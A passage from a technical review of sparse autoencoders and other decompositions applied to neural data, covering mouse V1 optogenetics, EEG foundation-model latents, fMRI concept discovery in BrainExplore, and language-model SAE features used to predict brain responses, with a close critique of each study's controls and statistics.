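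Interventions in a living brain can instead test how neurons affect perception. In *Different Inhibitory Interneuron Cell Classes Make Distinct Contributions to Visual Contrast Perception*, Cone, Scantlen and colleagues (2019) used light to activate one type of neuron in V1 on a random half of trials while mice tried to detect a faint pattern. Activating SST neurons raised the median contrast the mice needed from 6.6% to 12.0%. Activating VIP neurons lowered it from 6.5% to 2.8%, which makes sense because VIP neurons mainly inhibit other inhibitory neurons. Each group had only three mice, but the effect was significant in most individual sessions.

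Activating SST neurons changed what the mice could see, whereas removing SST latents from POYO+ changed only whether a classifier could identify which kind of mouse a recording came from. This difference remains even for variables that matter to the animal, because a decoder uses any signal that correlates with its target, including signals that the rest of the brain doesn't use. If an ablation stops POYO+ from predicting running speed, the network evidently used those latents to predict it, but a mouse doesn't need to read its speed from its visual cortex to run.

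In brain experiments, light drives many neurons together in a way that may never occur naturally. A closer test of a latent would activate the pattern of neurons it represents. With a dictionary learned directly from a recording, researchers would know which pattern to activate. The extra network in POYO+ makes it easier to pool data, but its latents are harder to test in an animal because each lies several nonlinear layers away from the neurons and many different patterns could activate it.

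### Clinical concepts in EEG models

EEG foundation models learn from large collections of unlabelled recordings, for example by filling in hidden stretches of signal. Researchers then adapt them to a medical task. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) ran TopK autoencoders on three such models. They had first trained each model further to tell normal from abnormal recordings, using clinical EEGs from 3,036 people. About 30% of the recordings were abnormal.

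| Model | Hours of data in original training | Layers | Units per layer | AUC without SAE | Average AUC with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM | 585,000 (also heart, muscle and breathing signals) | 3 | 128 | 0.954 | 0.951 |
| REVE | 60,000 | 22 | 512 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| LaBraM | 2,500 | 12 | 200 | 0.939 | 0.933 |

Replacing a layer's activity with the SAE's reconstruction barely affected the diagnosis, but the SAEs were not always very sparse. The researchers increased the number of active latents along with the dictionary size, and in most layers of SleepFM and REVE they preferred a dictionary eight times as large as the layer, with 64 active latents. In SleepFM, 64 is half the number of units in the layer, so good reconstruction is unsurprising.

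The more demanding test was whether the latents could change one clinical concept without disturbing another. The concepts were abnormality, age, sex and two kinds of medication. To make an abnormal recording look normal, for example, the researchers ranked the latents by how closely their directions matched the direction for abnormality. They then set a growing fraction $f$ of them, from the top of the ranking down, to the average values in normal recordings. Two linear classifiers, which they had fitted beforehand, measured how well the edited activity still revealed the target concept and another concept, such as age. The score is the area between the two curves,

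$$\Delta=\int_0^1\big[\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{other}}(f)-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{target}}(f)\big]\,df,$$

minus the same area when they changed latents in random order. A selective edit makes the target unreadable early on while the other concept stays readable. Once every latent has its average value, all recordings look the same and both classifiers can only guess, so the order of the damage is what counts.

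How selectively an edit could remove a concept varied by model and layer. Edits removed abnormality or age fairly selectively in the later layers of SleepFM, as they did anti-seizure medication in the last layer of LaBraM. In REVE, abnormality was easy to decode, but no edit removed it selectively. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call the worst cases, such as age in the fourth layer of LaBraM, "wrecking-ball" interventions because the target concept and the other concept degraded together. Even when latents looked cleanly related to one concept, editing them did not always affect that concept selectively.

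This design is more informative than the SST ablation because it includes a random order and a second concept. A large, indiscriminate edit should damage both readings, so the second classifier helps guard against mistaking a strong edit for a precise one. Still, some of the entanglement may come from the patients. If older people in the dataset have abnormal EEGs more often, a classifier for age will partly detect abnormality, and removing one will damage the other even if the model represents them along separate directions. Repeating the test on age-matched groups of patients would separate these explanations.

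Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues also trained a small network to translate the edited activity back into an EEG spectrum, which shows how strong the signal is at each frequency. They edited SleepFM's activity for one representative abnormal recording, changing 104 and then 164 of 1,024 latents. The excess slow waves faded and the alpha rhythm (about 8 to 12 cycles per second) returned. With 164 latents changed, the spectrum matched the normal range.

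They describe this as "physical proof" of targeted manipulation, but the edit moves latents towards the normal average, so a sufficiently large edit will make the spectrum look normal whatever the latents mean. Editing 164 random latents would be a useful comparison. The translation recovers only the strength of each frequency, not its timing, so it can't show whether the edit removed the sharp spikes typical of epilepsy.

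All five concepts came from the patients' records. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues acknowledge that the method "verifies rather than discovers". It would miss any latent for a pattern that doctors have not yet named.

### Matching the size of the edits

Researchers can also change the EEG itself and see which latents react. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) showed that labeling latents by these reactions can be misleading. For example, a latent that reacts strongly to removing the alpha rhythm may not represent that rhythm.

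They studied two EEG models, CBraMod and REVE, and DINOv3, a model trained on images, which received each stretch of EEG as a picture. The data came from three public datasets, in which people imagined movements, did mental arithmetic or imagined speaking. With SAEs at three depths in each model, this made 27 combinations of model, dataset and depth. For each, they removed either the alpha band (8 to 12 Hz) or an equally wide control band (30 to 34 Hz), then measured how much this changed the share of time each latent was active, averaged over all latents.

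Removing alpha had a larger effect than removing the control band in all 27 combinations, by a factor of 7.33 on average. But EEG is much stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha also distorted the signal more, by a factor of 3.4 to 8.3 depending on the dataset.

Cao and colleagues therefore made the two edits equally large on every trial by blending the more distorted signal with the original. If removing alpha distorts a trial eight times as much as the other edit, the blend is one part alpha-free signal to seven parts original. Most of the apparent preference for alpha then disappeared. The average ratio fell to 1.42, with a median of 1.24, and eight of the 27 combinations no longer favoured alpha.

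Even the remaining preference depends on how one measures the size of an edit. When the researchers left the edits unmatched and divided each response by the distortion the edit caused, the ratio was 1.32. When they divided by the energy removed, it was 0.28, which would mean that the latents respond more to the control band. Energy grows with the square of a signal's strength, so dividing by it penalises large edits heavily. If an edit eight times as large produces eight times the response, dividing by distortion gives a ratio of 1, but dividing by energy gives about one eighth. Matching the edits beforehand is better because it doesn't require assumptions about how responses grow with edit size.

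The latents that had looked most responsive to alpha were also poor alpha detectors in unedited recordings. Their average correlation with alpha strength was -0.07. Their average absolute correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.10 for other latents active equally often. This difference appeared in all 27 combinations, so these latents are somewhat related to alpha, but a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variance. They might follow something more specific that this test would miss, such as alpha in one part of the head or in short bursts. Cao and colleagues picked these latents using edits of unmatched size, so some may have qualified only because they react to any large change.

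TopK may also contribute to the confusion. It keeps exactly 32 latents active at a time, so when an edit weakens one enough to drop out, another replaces it. The replacement's activity changes even if it is unrelated to alpha. Many latents across the dictionary can therefore respond to the edit even if none of them represents alpha.

After matching, the remaining preference averaged 1.81 in REVE and 1.41 in CBraMod, but only 1.02 in DINOv3, which had never been trained on EEG. This suggests that training on EEG makes a model more sensitive to alpha, although the test recordings came from only 2, 4 and 15 people in the three datasets. Another explanation is a general sensitivity to slow waves. *Aperiodic and Low-Frequency Spectral Bias in Reconstruction based EEG Foundation Models* argues that models trained to reconstruct EEG are biased towards low frequencies, and REVE was trained this way.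 Repeating the matched test with control bands just below and just above alpha would distinguish between the two explanations, because a general bias towards slow waves should make the band below alpha matter at least as much as alpha.

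## Human fMRI: sparse autoencoders compared with older decompositions

*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) applied SAEs directly to human fMRI responses, whereas the EEG studies applied them to artificial networks. It also applied three older methods to the fMRI responses and scored all four methods by the same automatic procedure.

Xie, Douglas and colleagues had already compared sparse coding with older methods on fMRI in *Decoding the Encoding of Functional Brain Networks* (2016). They decomposed 304 scans from 51 people, then used the strengths of the resulting patterns to predict whether a person was watching a video, hearing a voice or resting. Sparse coding with an L1 penalty beat four versions of independent component analysis, and non-negative matrix factorisation did worst. The sparse coding method pushed each voxel to take part in only a few patterns, but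 any number of patterns could be active at once. An SAE instead pushes each response to use only a few patterns, each of which can involve every voxel.

### Four decompositions of the same responses

Wasserman and colleagues used the Natural Scenes Dataset, the same fMRI recordings of eight people that Klindt and colleagues used for their K-means analysis. The recordings cover about 40,000 voxels per person and come from a 7-tesla scanner, whose stronger magnet gives finer detail than the usual 3-tesla one. The researchers decomposed each visual region separately, so $x$ is one region's response to one photograph.

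They compared the SAE with three methods:

- PCA finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) builds each response from parts that can only add up and never cancel.
- Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose strengths are statistically independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the others.

The researchers used single voxels as a baseline. They counted each voxel as two patterns, one for high activity and one for low, and did the same for each PCA and ICA direction.

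The SAE was a simple one, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. It had far more directions than the older methods. ICA and NMF used only as many components as PCA needed to explain 90%, 95% or 98% of the variance. For the main comparison, the researchers pooled four SAEs, which together had nine latents for every voxel in a region.

### How software names a pattern

Neuroscientists usually name a pattern by looking at the images that activate it and deciding what those images have in common, which is impractical for tens of thousands of patterns. *BrainSCUBA* had already automated caption writing for single voxels. Wasserman and colleagues automated both naming the patterns and checking the names.

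The researchers first picked more than 10,000 patterns, choosing those whose top images looked most alike. For each one, a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in images and text) described the 16 images that activated the pattern most. A language model then used the descriptions to propose concepts that at least half of the images shared, such as "brushing teeth" or "stone building". Merging near-duplicates left about 1,300 concepts.

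Next they labelled every image in the dataset. A quick comparison of image and text narrowed the list to 300 plausible concepts per image, and a vision-language model answered yes or no for each. It checked every "yes" a second time under stricter instructions. With these labels in place, scoring a new pattern only requires counting. The score for a pattern and a concept $h$ is

$$\text{score} = r_h \times \frac{\text{top images labelled } h}{\text{all top images}},$$

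where the top images are the 0.2% that activate the pattern most, and $r_h$ is a correction of up to 2 that favours rare concepts. The researchers matched concepts to patterns on half of the images and reported scores from the other half.

That second half contains about 5,000 measured responses per person, so the top 0.2% is only ten images. A "match" at this threshold can be quite loose, because if a concept is rare enough to get the full correction, three matching images out of the ten are enough for a score above 0.5.

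The number of matched concepts can also be larger than the number of features, because one feature can match several related concepts. One photograph of a surfer was labeled "surfer", "surfing", "surfboard", "waves", "rolling waves" and "water activities", among many others. A single feature that responds to such pictures could match all six.

The method is also limited to what its dictionary can describe in words. In V1, where neurons respond to small edges, no method matched more than 2% of the concepts. In the extrastriate body area, which responds to bodies and actions, the SAE and ICA together matched 18.8%. Wasserman and colleagues attribute the difference partly to language being better suited to describing what later areas represent.

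### The comparison

The table gives the number of concepts that at least one pattern matched, averaged over the eight people.

| Method | Measured only, score above 0.5 | Measured only, above 0.8 | With predicted responses, above 0.5 | With predicted responses, above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single voxels | 42.1 | 4.5 | 86.5 | 15.9 |
| PCA | 20.4 | 4.2 | 78.5 | 11.1 |
| NMF | 19.2 | 3.0 | 61.5 | 10.4 |
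| ICA | 11.8 | 2.9 | 207.0 | 34.9 |
| SAE | 104.6 | 17.8 | 218.9 | 50.5 |
| SAE and ICA pooled | 104.5 | 17.9 | 250.1 | 58.0 |

With measured responses only, the SAE matched more than twice as many concepts as single voxels did, and it came first in all eight people. The three older methods did worse than single voxels, so looking for combinations of voxels evidently doesn't guarantee an improvement. Klindt and colleagues, by contrast, found that K-means clusters were more interpretable than voxels in every area.

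ICA does nearly as well as the SAE once the researchers add about 120,000 responses that an artificial network predicted for new photographs. At the 0.5 threshold, the SAE leads by an average of 12 concepts, with a standard error of about 11 when calculated person by person, and ICA leads in three of the eight people. The SAE has a clearer advantage at the stricter threshold of 0.8, where it leads in seven of the eight.

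With predicted responses included, a single ICA decomposition matched more concepts than a single SAE in every region except the visual word form area, where ICA found almost nothing. Pooling the two methods matched the most concepts, so each finds some that the other misses. Wasserman and colleagues are right that SAEs are a useful addition, but the results don't show that SAEs should replace ICA when there is enough clean data.

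They also report far larger numbers of interpretable *patterns*. With predicted responses, a single SAE produced 8,858, compared with 5,905 for voxels and 226 for ICA. But four pooled SAEs matched at most 262 concepts in any one person, so on average dozens of patterns must share each concept. Some may be the same concept in different regions, and others may be finer distinctions that the dictionary has no words for. They could also divide the same activity in several ways, like the twelve latents that split one pedalling cycle. The researchers removed patterns whose voxel weights correlated above 0.5 with a better one, but the remaining patterns could still overlap considerably.

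### Dictionary size and sparsity

A method with nine latents per voxel has many more chances to match a concept than one with a few dozen components. Splitting the images into two halves partly addresses this. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of images and gets the full correction for rarity. Ten random images will include at least three examples, enough to pass, about 1% of the time. Many patterns in a large dictionary will pass by luck on the first half, but the one chosen for the concept still has only about a 1% chance of passing by luck on the second.

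A large dictionary has another advantage that new images don't remove. If a region carries information about surfing, some direction in its activity space will separate surfing from other scenes. The more directions a dictionary has, the closer one of them is likely to be to that direction, even if they are arbitrary. In a plane, the nearest of four evenly spaced directions can be 45 degrees from the target, while the nearest of sixteen is never more than about 11 degrees away.

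To test the effect of dictionary size, Wasserman and colleagues trained SAEs with half to four times as many latents as voxels, at four levels of sparsity penalty. Without a penalty, the smallest dictionary matched 12.1% of the concepts and the largest matched 18.2%. With the strongest penalty, they matched 22.0% and 25.0%. The smallest dictionary with the strongest penalty therefore matched more concepts than a dictionary eight times as large with no penalty, and it also did so at the 0.8 threshold (3.6% compared with 2.2%).

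These scores come from the same half of the images used to choose the matches, so chance inflates them somewhat. The largest dictionaries should benefit most from chance because they have the most candidates, yet they had only a small advantage under a strong penalty. This strengthens the evidence that size isn't the main factor. The single-voxel baseline also had many candidates but matched far fewer concepts than the SAE, which supports the same conclusion.

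Neither result fully answers the objection, because even the smallest SAE may have had many more directions than ICA. The paper also doesn't compare the SAE with an equal number of random combinations of voxels. In the heart recordings, this kind of control accounted for most of the correlation.

### Responses that an artificial network predicted

The predicted responses come from an encoding model that Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains*. It passes a photograph through DINOv2, a network trained on images without any brain data, and takes features from five of its layers. Each voxel in each person has its own list of 256 numbers, which determines the image regions and features used to predict its response. The rest of the model is the same for every voxel and person. In four people, its predictions explained on average 69% of the variance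 not due to noise, compared with 49% for a plain regression on DINOv2 features.

Some of the patterns may come from the image model rather than the brain, because the predicted responses are computed from DINOv2's image features. If DINOv2 distinguishes surfing from other beach scenes, the predicted responses may do so too, even where the real voxels don't. Wasserman and colleagues write that everything they find arises from brain activity because their decompositions use no image features, but this is true only of the measured responses.

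Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, showed that the same model can supply information absent from its brain data. They removed responses to every image of a broad category, such as animals, from everyone's fMRI data and trained the model on the rest. They then used the model's predicted responses to the missing images to help train a decoder, a network that reconstructs pictures from fMRI. The predictions restored 41% of the decoder's lost ability to recover the right objects. They traced this benefit to the model's pretrained image network. When they replaced that network with an untrained one, the predictions gave almost no benefit.

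The experiment also supports using predicted data. Kim and colleagues tested the decoder on measured brain responses to the missing category, so the predictions must have resembled those responses to some extent. DINOv2 and the visual cortex seem to organise images similarly enough for the model to help predict the cortex's responses. A pattern found in predicted responses may therefore be real, but it needs confirmation in measured ones.

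Wasserman and colleagues reply that they check every explanation on measured responses, but their final score averages a score on measured responses with one on predicted responses. A pattern that scores 0.2 on the first and 0.9 on the second gets 0.55 and counts as a match. An appendix separates the effects of training and scoring, and the following table combines its results with those for the first participant.

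| Responses used for training | Responses used for scoring | Concepts ICA matched | Concepts SAE matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Measured | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Measured and predicted | Measured | 10.0% | 8.2% |
| Measured and predicted | Measured and predicted | 18.3% | 17.4% |

The first two rows are not perfectly comparable. Single voxels need no training, so their score should be the same in both rows, but it is 2.9% in one and 3.8% in the other. The SAE's gain from 6.2% to 8.2% could reflect the same unexplained difference. ICA's gain is much too large to be explained this way, so training on predicted responses clearly helped ICA find patterns that also appear in the measured data.

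ICA probably did badly on measured responses because they were too few and too noisy, not because its assumptions were wrong for the visual cortex. When trained on cleaner data, it matched slightly more concepts than the SAE on this person's real responses. The SAE's main strength may be that it works better with limited, noisy data, which is valuable because most fMRI datasets are much smaller than this one.

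The last two rows show that about half of the matches depend on including predicted responses in the score. Some of these matches could reflect features of DINOv2 that the brain doesn't share. Others could reflect real patterns that ten noisy measured responses are too few to confirm.

Predicted responses are close to zero in noisy voxels, so a single SAE encoder produced very different levels of sparsity for predicted and measured data. The researchers therefore gave each kind of data its own encoder and shared only the decoder. A latent stands for the same pattern of voxels in both, but different rules determine when it is active. It could respond to surfing in the predicted data and to something vaguer in the measured data, and the averaged score would hide the difference.

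It seems best to treat matches that rely on predicted responses as hypotheses. *Discovering visual categorical selectivity across whole* (2025), which used an encoding model to find the images that most activate each part of the brain, presents its results as ideas to test in future fMRI experiments. Wasserman and colleagues likewise say that new findings need targeted experiments to validate them definitively.

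### Agreement between people

If the patterns reflect how the visual cortex works, the same region should yield similar concepts in different people. Wasserman and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of concepts found in everyone in a group by the number found in at least one member. If two people have 100 concepts each and share 80, the overlap is 80 divided by 120, or 0.67. An asterisk marks values significantly higher than chance (p < 0.05).

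| Region | Responds mainly to | Two people | Four people | Eight people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrastriate body area | Bodies and actions | 0.84* | 0.72* | 0.61* |
| Fusiform body area | Bodies | 0.76 | 0.60* | 0.48* |
| Fusiform face area | Faces | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.42* |
| Occipital face area | Faces | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Parahippocampal place area | Scenes | 0.75 | 0.58* | 0.44* |
| Occipital place area | Scenes | 0.80* | 0.66* | 0.55* |
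| Retrosplenial cortex | Scenes | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Visual word form area | Written words | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Occipital word form area | Written words | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.38* |

The overlap was significant in only two of the nine regions for pairs of people, and in six for all eight people together. The other three regions showed no significant overlap in either comparison. To estimate chance, the researchers shuffled which region each person's concepts came from. Even a high overlap, such as the 0.73 in the fusiform face area, can fail to reach significance if unrelated regions in two people share nearly as many concepts. Much of the agreement probably comes from concepts that appear in most regions.

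The encoding model may also add to the agreement. It predicts every participant's responses from the same image features and mostly the same weights, so the eight sets of predictions are less independent than measured responses from eight brains would be. Repeating the analysis with only measured responses would remove this influence but leave fewer concepts to compare.

The results of two other checks are consistent with what neuroscientists already knew. When the researchers scored the average activity of whole regions, the fusiform face area matched people and faces, and the place areas matched locations. They also compared the top images of individual SAE patterns across people. The overlaps were modest, but regions with similar functions had more similar patterns. These results suggest that the procedure picks up real differences between regions, but they provide less support for the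 finer concepts, such as tied neckwear, that the paper presents as new.

### Compact patterns and mixed voxels

Wasserman and colleagues also found that SAE patterns tend to form compact clusters on the brain's surface, whereas ICA patterns are often scattered. The SAE received each response as a list of voxels, with no information about which ones were neighbours. The researchers consider compact patterns biologically plausible because neurons with similar functions are often close together.

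The evidence that the SAE's patterns are more compact is a set of brain maps shown side by side on the same colour scale, with no numerical measure of compactness. Neighbouring voxels can also have similar signals for reasons unrelated to features, such as a shared blood supply or head movement. The SAE also has so many latents that it can give small patches their own patterns, while ICA has to cover the region with fewer. Comparing dictionaries of equal size would show whether sparsity itself makes the patterns compact. Even then, a compact pattern isn't necessarily meaningful, since single voxels are as compact as possible but matched fewer concepts than the SAE.

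A more basic limit is that a voxel can respond to several concepts even if each of its neurons responds to only one. Wasserman and colleagues describe whole regions as "polysemantic" and note that voxels can take part in many concepts, but they don't claim that individual neurons do.

Averaging many neurons into one voxel can create the overlapping directions that people associate with superposition. Suppose every neuron responds to either faces or food, but not both. In one voxel, 60% of the neurons prefer faces and 40% prefer food. In its neighbour, 30% prefer faces and 70% prefer food. Faces then activate the two voxels along the direction (0.6, 0.3), and food activates them along (0.4, 0.7). The cosine similarity is 0.83, although no neuron responds to both. An SAE that separates faces from food in this example has undone mixing caused by the scanner.

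The number of latents also doesn't show whether individual neurons mix features. A dictionary with four latents per voxel is overcomplete relative to the recording, but even if every latent were a real feature, there would still be far more neurons than features. Recordings of single neurons in the same region could show whether the mixing happens within cells, but no analysis of fMRI alone can.

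### From a strong response to a specific one

Even a pattern that matches "surfing" perfectly on measured images might respond to something else surfing pictures share, such as waves, outstretched arms or bare legs. *BrainExplore* ranks images by how strongly they activate a pattern, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

*From Activation to Specificity* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, addressed this problem using AI-generated pictures of 260 concepts. AI models edited some of these pictures to remove the concept while keeping the rest, for example by replacing the writing on a sign with painted shapes. They also generated pictures of related things, such as a beach or a wave for surfing. The encoding model then predicted the response to each picture. A group of voxels counted as specific only if its predicted response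 to the concept was stronger than its response to the related pictures and edited versions that activated it most.

When the researchers chose voxels by the strength of their response, as earlier studies had done, about 70% of the apparent discoveries were not specific to the concept. For example, the voxels that an earlier method had linked to surfing also responded strongly to related scenes without surfing. When the researchers chose voxels for their specificity instead, the share of false discoveries fell to 23%.

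The 70% figure doesn't apply directly to *BrainExplore*, because Golbari and colleagues tested groups of voxels rather than patterns from an SAE or ICA. An SAE pattern might separate surfing from waves better than a group of voxels does. The test is also demanding, since a single edit that still activates the voxels can cancel out several that don't. It relies heavily on the same encoding model, so a distinction that DINOv2 makes and the brain doesn't could pass the test.

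Golbari and colleagues partly checked their results against measured responses by searching the existing fMRI data for pictures of each concept and of related things. Voxels chosen for specificity preferred the concept by 0.71 on their scale, compared with 0.27 for voxels chosen by the earlier method. The edited pictures allow a more precise comparison, but nobody in the dataset had seen them. Scanning new participants while they view the original and edited pictures would test *BrainExplore*'s labels without relying on predicted responses. If a pattern represents surfing, its activity should drop when an edit removes the surfer and leaves the wave.

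## Language and vision models: using their sparse features to predict brain responses

A dictionary for fMRI is learned from only about ten thousand noisy responses per person. An AI model can process as much text or as many pictures as researchers want, and its activations have no measurement noise, so an SAE can learn a much larger dictionary from them. Several groups have used the latents of SAEs trained on language and vision models to predict how each voxel responds.

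### Encoding models and ambiguous weights

An encoding model predicts a voxel's response at time $t$ as a weighted sum of properties of the stimulus:

$$\hat{y}(t) = b + \sum_j w_j f_j(t).$$

Here $f_j(t)$ is the strength of property $j$, $w_j$ is its weight for this voxel, and $b$ is a baseline. For spoken stories, researchers first delay and smooth each $f_j$ to match the slow change in blood oxygen. They then choose the weights that minimise the squared error, usually with a penalty on large weights. Ridge regression, the most common version, penalises the sum of the squared weights. The model's score is the correlation $r$ between its predictions and the measured responses to material not used in fitting.

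The properties often come from an AI model. In *Connecting concepts in the brain by mapping cortical representations of semantic relations*, a small network called word2vec turned each word of a story into 300 numbers, and the researchers estimated 300 weights for each of 59,421 voxels. In *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) describe the chosen properties as a hypothesis about what information each voxel represents, and add that a voxel probably represents several kinds of information at once.

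Word2vec represents each word as a dense vector, in which nearly all the numbers are nonzero and a single one rarely has a clear meaning. To interpret a voxel's weights, researchers therefore have to translate them into directions that stand for concepts. If there are more concepts than dimensions, the translation isn't unique.

Suppose an embedding has two dimensions but represents three concepts, with time along (1, 0), space along (0, 1) and number along (0.71, 0.71). A regression gives a voxel the weights (0.71, 0.71). The voxel might prefer number, or it might prefer time and space equally, since both preferences lead to the same weights and the same prediction for every word. The dense model also can't fit a voxel that responds only to number. With these weights, it predicts a response of 1 to a word about number but also 0.71 to a word about time or space.

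Zeng and Gallant (2025) tried to remove this ambiguity in *Disentangling Superpositions* with their Sparse Concept Encoding Model. It converts dense word embeddings into a larger set of sparse, non-negative numbers, each meant to stand for one concept. In the example, time, space and number would each get an axis. A voxel that prefers number would have weights of (0, 0, 1), and one that prefers time and space would have (0.71, 0.71, 0). A word about time should now activate only the voxel that prefers time and space, so brain data can be used to test which of the two descriptions is right. This works only because the conversion is nonlinear. If the new numbers were just weighted sums of the old ones, a regression on them could make only predictions that the dense model could already make.

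Non-negative feature values make the weights easier to interpret. On a dense axis with time words at one end and place words at the other, a positive weight could mean that places raise the response or that times lower it. If a feature is zero when its concept is absent, a positive weight means that the concept raises the predicted response.

Zeng and Gallant applied the sparse model to fMRI from people listening to stories. It separated overlapping cortical maps for time, space and number. It predicted the responses as well as dense models did, so the brain data did not favour the sparse description over the dense one. The case for the sparse model depends on it being easier to interpret and on the assumption that its concepts are the right ones.

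When the new predictors tend to be active together, it can still be unclear which one a voxel responds to. Suppose a "doctor" latent and a "hospital" latent coincide 95% of the time, and a voxel responds only to doctors. The correct weights are 1 and 0, but weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same prediction whenever both latents are active. Ridge regression favors the even split because it penalizes the sum of squared weights, which is then 0.5 instead of 1. LASSO, a regression with an L1 penalty, sets many weights to exactly zero. It penalizes both solutions equally, so noise in the few cases where only one latent is active can determine which latent gets the weight.

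Researchers can also constrain the weights instead of the predictors. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* models a face region using only the face-selective units of an image network, with sparse and positive weights. This prevents the model from fitting a face region by combining scene units and subtracting others, but using only face-selective units assumes part of the expected result.

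### Kinds of meaning and the cortical map

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked which kinds of latent predict brain responses. They trained SAEs on two language models, GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4 sorted the latents into five categories: semantic, syntactic, lexical (tied to a word's form), uncertainty (about the model's next word) and other. Two graduate students checked a sample of the labels. The brain data came from LeBel and colleagues' dataset, in which eight people each heard 27 stories, about six hours in total.

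The table shows average correlations in language areas for the layer of GPT-2 XL that predicted them best.

| Predictors | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL's original activity | 0.310 |
| All SAE latents | 0.304 |
| Semantic latents only | 0.285 |
| A language model's answers to yes/no questions | 0.278 |
| Principal components | 0.251 |
| Random latents with the same total variance as the semantic ones | 0.213 |
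| The same number of random latents | 0.198 |
| Human ratings of single words | 0.194 |
| All latents except the semantic ones | 0.189 |

The SAE had about ten times as many latents as the layer has units, yet it predicted brain responses slightly less well than the units did. The semantic latents, 41% of the dictionary, achieved 94% of the full dictionary's correlation, or 88% of its explained variance. This agrees with earlier studies in which meaning mattered more than grammar for predicting responses in language areas.

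The random baselines are harder to understand, because the 6,700 random latents did barely better than a model with no semantic latents. If Guo and colleagues drew them from the whole dictionary, about 2,750 would be semantic, and these should predict brain responses fairly well because many semantic latents carry overlapping information. Guo and colleagues also report that removing the semantic latents lowered $r^2$ by 0.14, but the full model's $r^2$ is only 0.092, and a squared correlation can't fall below zero. They may have used a different measure for the ablation, but the size of the semantic advantage is uncertain until they explain these numbers.

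The yes/no questions did almost as well as the semantic latents, and the meaning of each question is clear from the start. In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) began with 606 such questions about short stretches of story and obtained an accurate model with only 35. An SAE could still find properties that none of the questions cover.

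For their main test, Guo and colleagues divided the semantic latents into five groups (concrete things, events, emotions, social life and space) and the language areas into five regions. They used three earlier research programmes to predict which 10 of the 25 combinations would show the strongest links. Seven combinations were statistically significant, and six of those were among the 10 predicted, which would happen by chance about 0.7% of the time. Across all 25 combinations, the rank correlation between the predictions and the observed correlations was 0.72, out of a possible maximum of about 0.85 when 10 of 25 are predicted.

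The SAE seems to recover a real pattern. Some regions are easier to predict than others whatever the latents represent, and the predictions happen to favour those regions, but a map with only these regional differences would match the predictions at about 0.23, so they can't explain the result. The pattern was already known, however. LeBel and colleagues note that researchers had previously mapped meaning across the cortex with a dense embedding of 985 numbers per word.

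Guo and colleagues estimated that their 6,700 semantic latents vary along only about 1,200 effective dimensions. They used the participation ratio, $(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$. Six hours of scanning gives about 10,800 scans, and successive scans are similar. The data can therefore support conclusions about large groups of latents, but the weight on a single latent means little.

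### Describing a voxel with 18 latents

In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) tried to interpret individual voxels. Eight people heard 200 varied sentences three times each in a 7-tesla scanner. The researchers averaged the three responses to each sentence and kept only voxels that responded reliably.

Lepori and colleagues took their predictors from a ready-made Matryoshka SAE for the language model Gemma 2 2B. This type of SAE has nested sets of latents. The first set must give a rough reconstruction on its own, and each later set adds latents to capture what the earlier ones missed, so early latents tend to be general and late ones specific. The researchers averaged each latent's activation over the words of a sentence and added surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the words are, as another predictor. For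 each voxel, they used LASSO to select a few latents, then ridge regression to estimate the weights of those latents and surprisal together.

On average, 18 of the 32,000 latents were enough to predict a voxel about as well as Gemma's 2,304 original units did. The method outperformed several earlier interpretable models, including Zeng and Gallant's. However, that comparison used separate sentences, and Gemma's latents can reflect the whole sentence up to the current word, while Zeng and Gallant's predictors describe each word without its context.

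Lepori and colleagues first tested the method on voxels whose preferences they already knew from an earlier analysis of the same data. Surprisal alone was enough to predict voxels that respond to hard sentences. Predicting voxels that prefer abstract or concrete sentences also required latents. Among the 160 voxels that prefer abstract sentences, LASSO gave a negative weight to a latent for places and scenes in 156 and a positive weight to a latent for emotions and relationships in 144. These weights are consistent with the voxels' known preferences.

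Agreement between people is weaker support for a specific latent than it seems, because all eight heard the same 200 sentences. If two latents happened to be active in the same sentences, LASSO could choose the wrong one for every person. A latent's label can also mislead. Two of the latents that LASSO selected most often in language areas are active only on the first word fragment of a sentence. Averaging their activity over the sentence turned them into a measure of how many fragments it contained. Because all the sentences had the same number of words, this measure mostly tracked rare words, which the model splits into more fragments.

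Some voxels respond reliably to language but fit neither of the known patterns, difficulty and abstractness. Lepori and colleagues picked 160 of these "ghost" voxels and tested whether the latents selected for one voxel could predict another's responses with the same signs. Most could not, but 32 voxels formed a group that shared ten latents, including latents for emotions and relationships, people taking part in events, and possessive pronouns. The researchers concluded that these 32 voxels respond to content about people.

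Lepori and colleagues then searched 1,490 further ghost voxels across the left hemisphere. In five of the eight people, they found more than three voxels that the ten latents predicted well and with mostly matching signs. Of these 178 voxels, 80.3% lay in the left temporoparietal junction, a region that other studies link to thinking about what people believe and want, compared with 23.3% of the well-predicted voxels without matching signs. The search did not use location, so this is good evidence that the group is more than an accident of the regression. But neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, so the result counts as five confirmations, one per person, rather than 178. The team also did not run a separate scan to locate this region in each participant.

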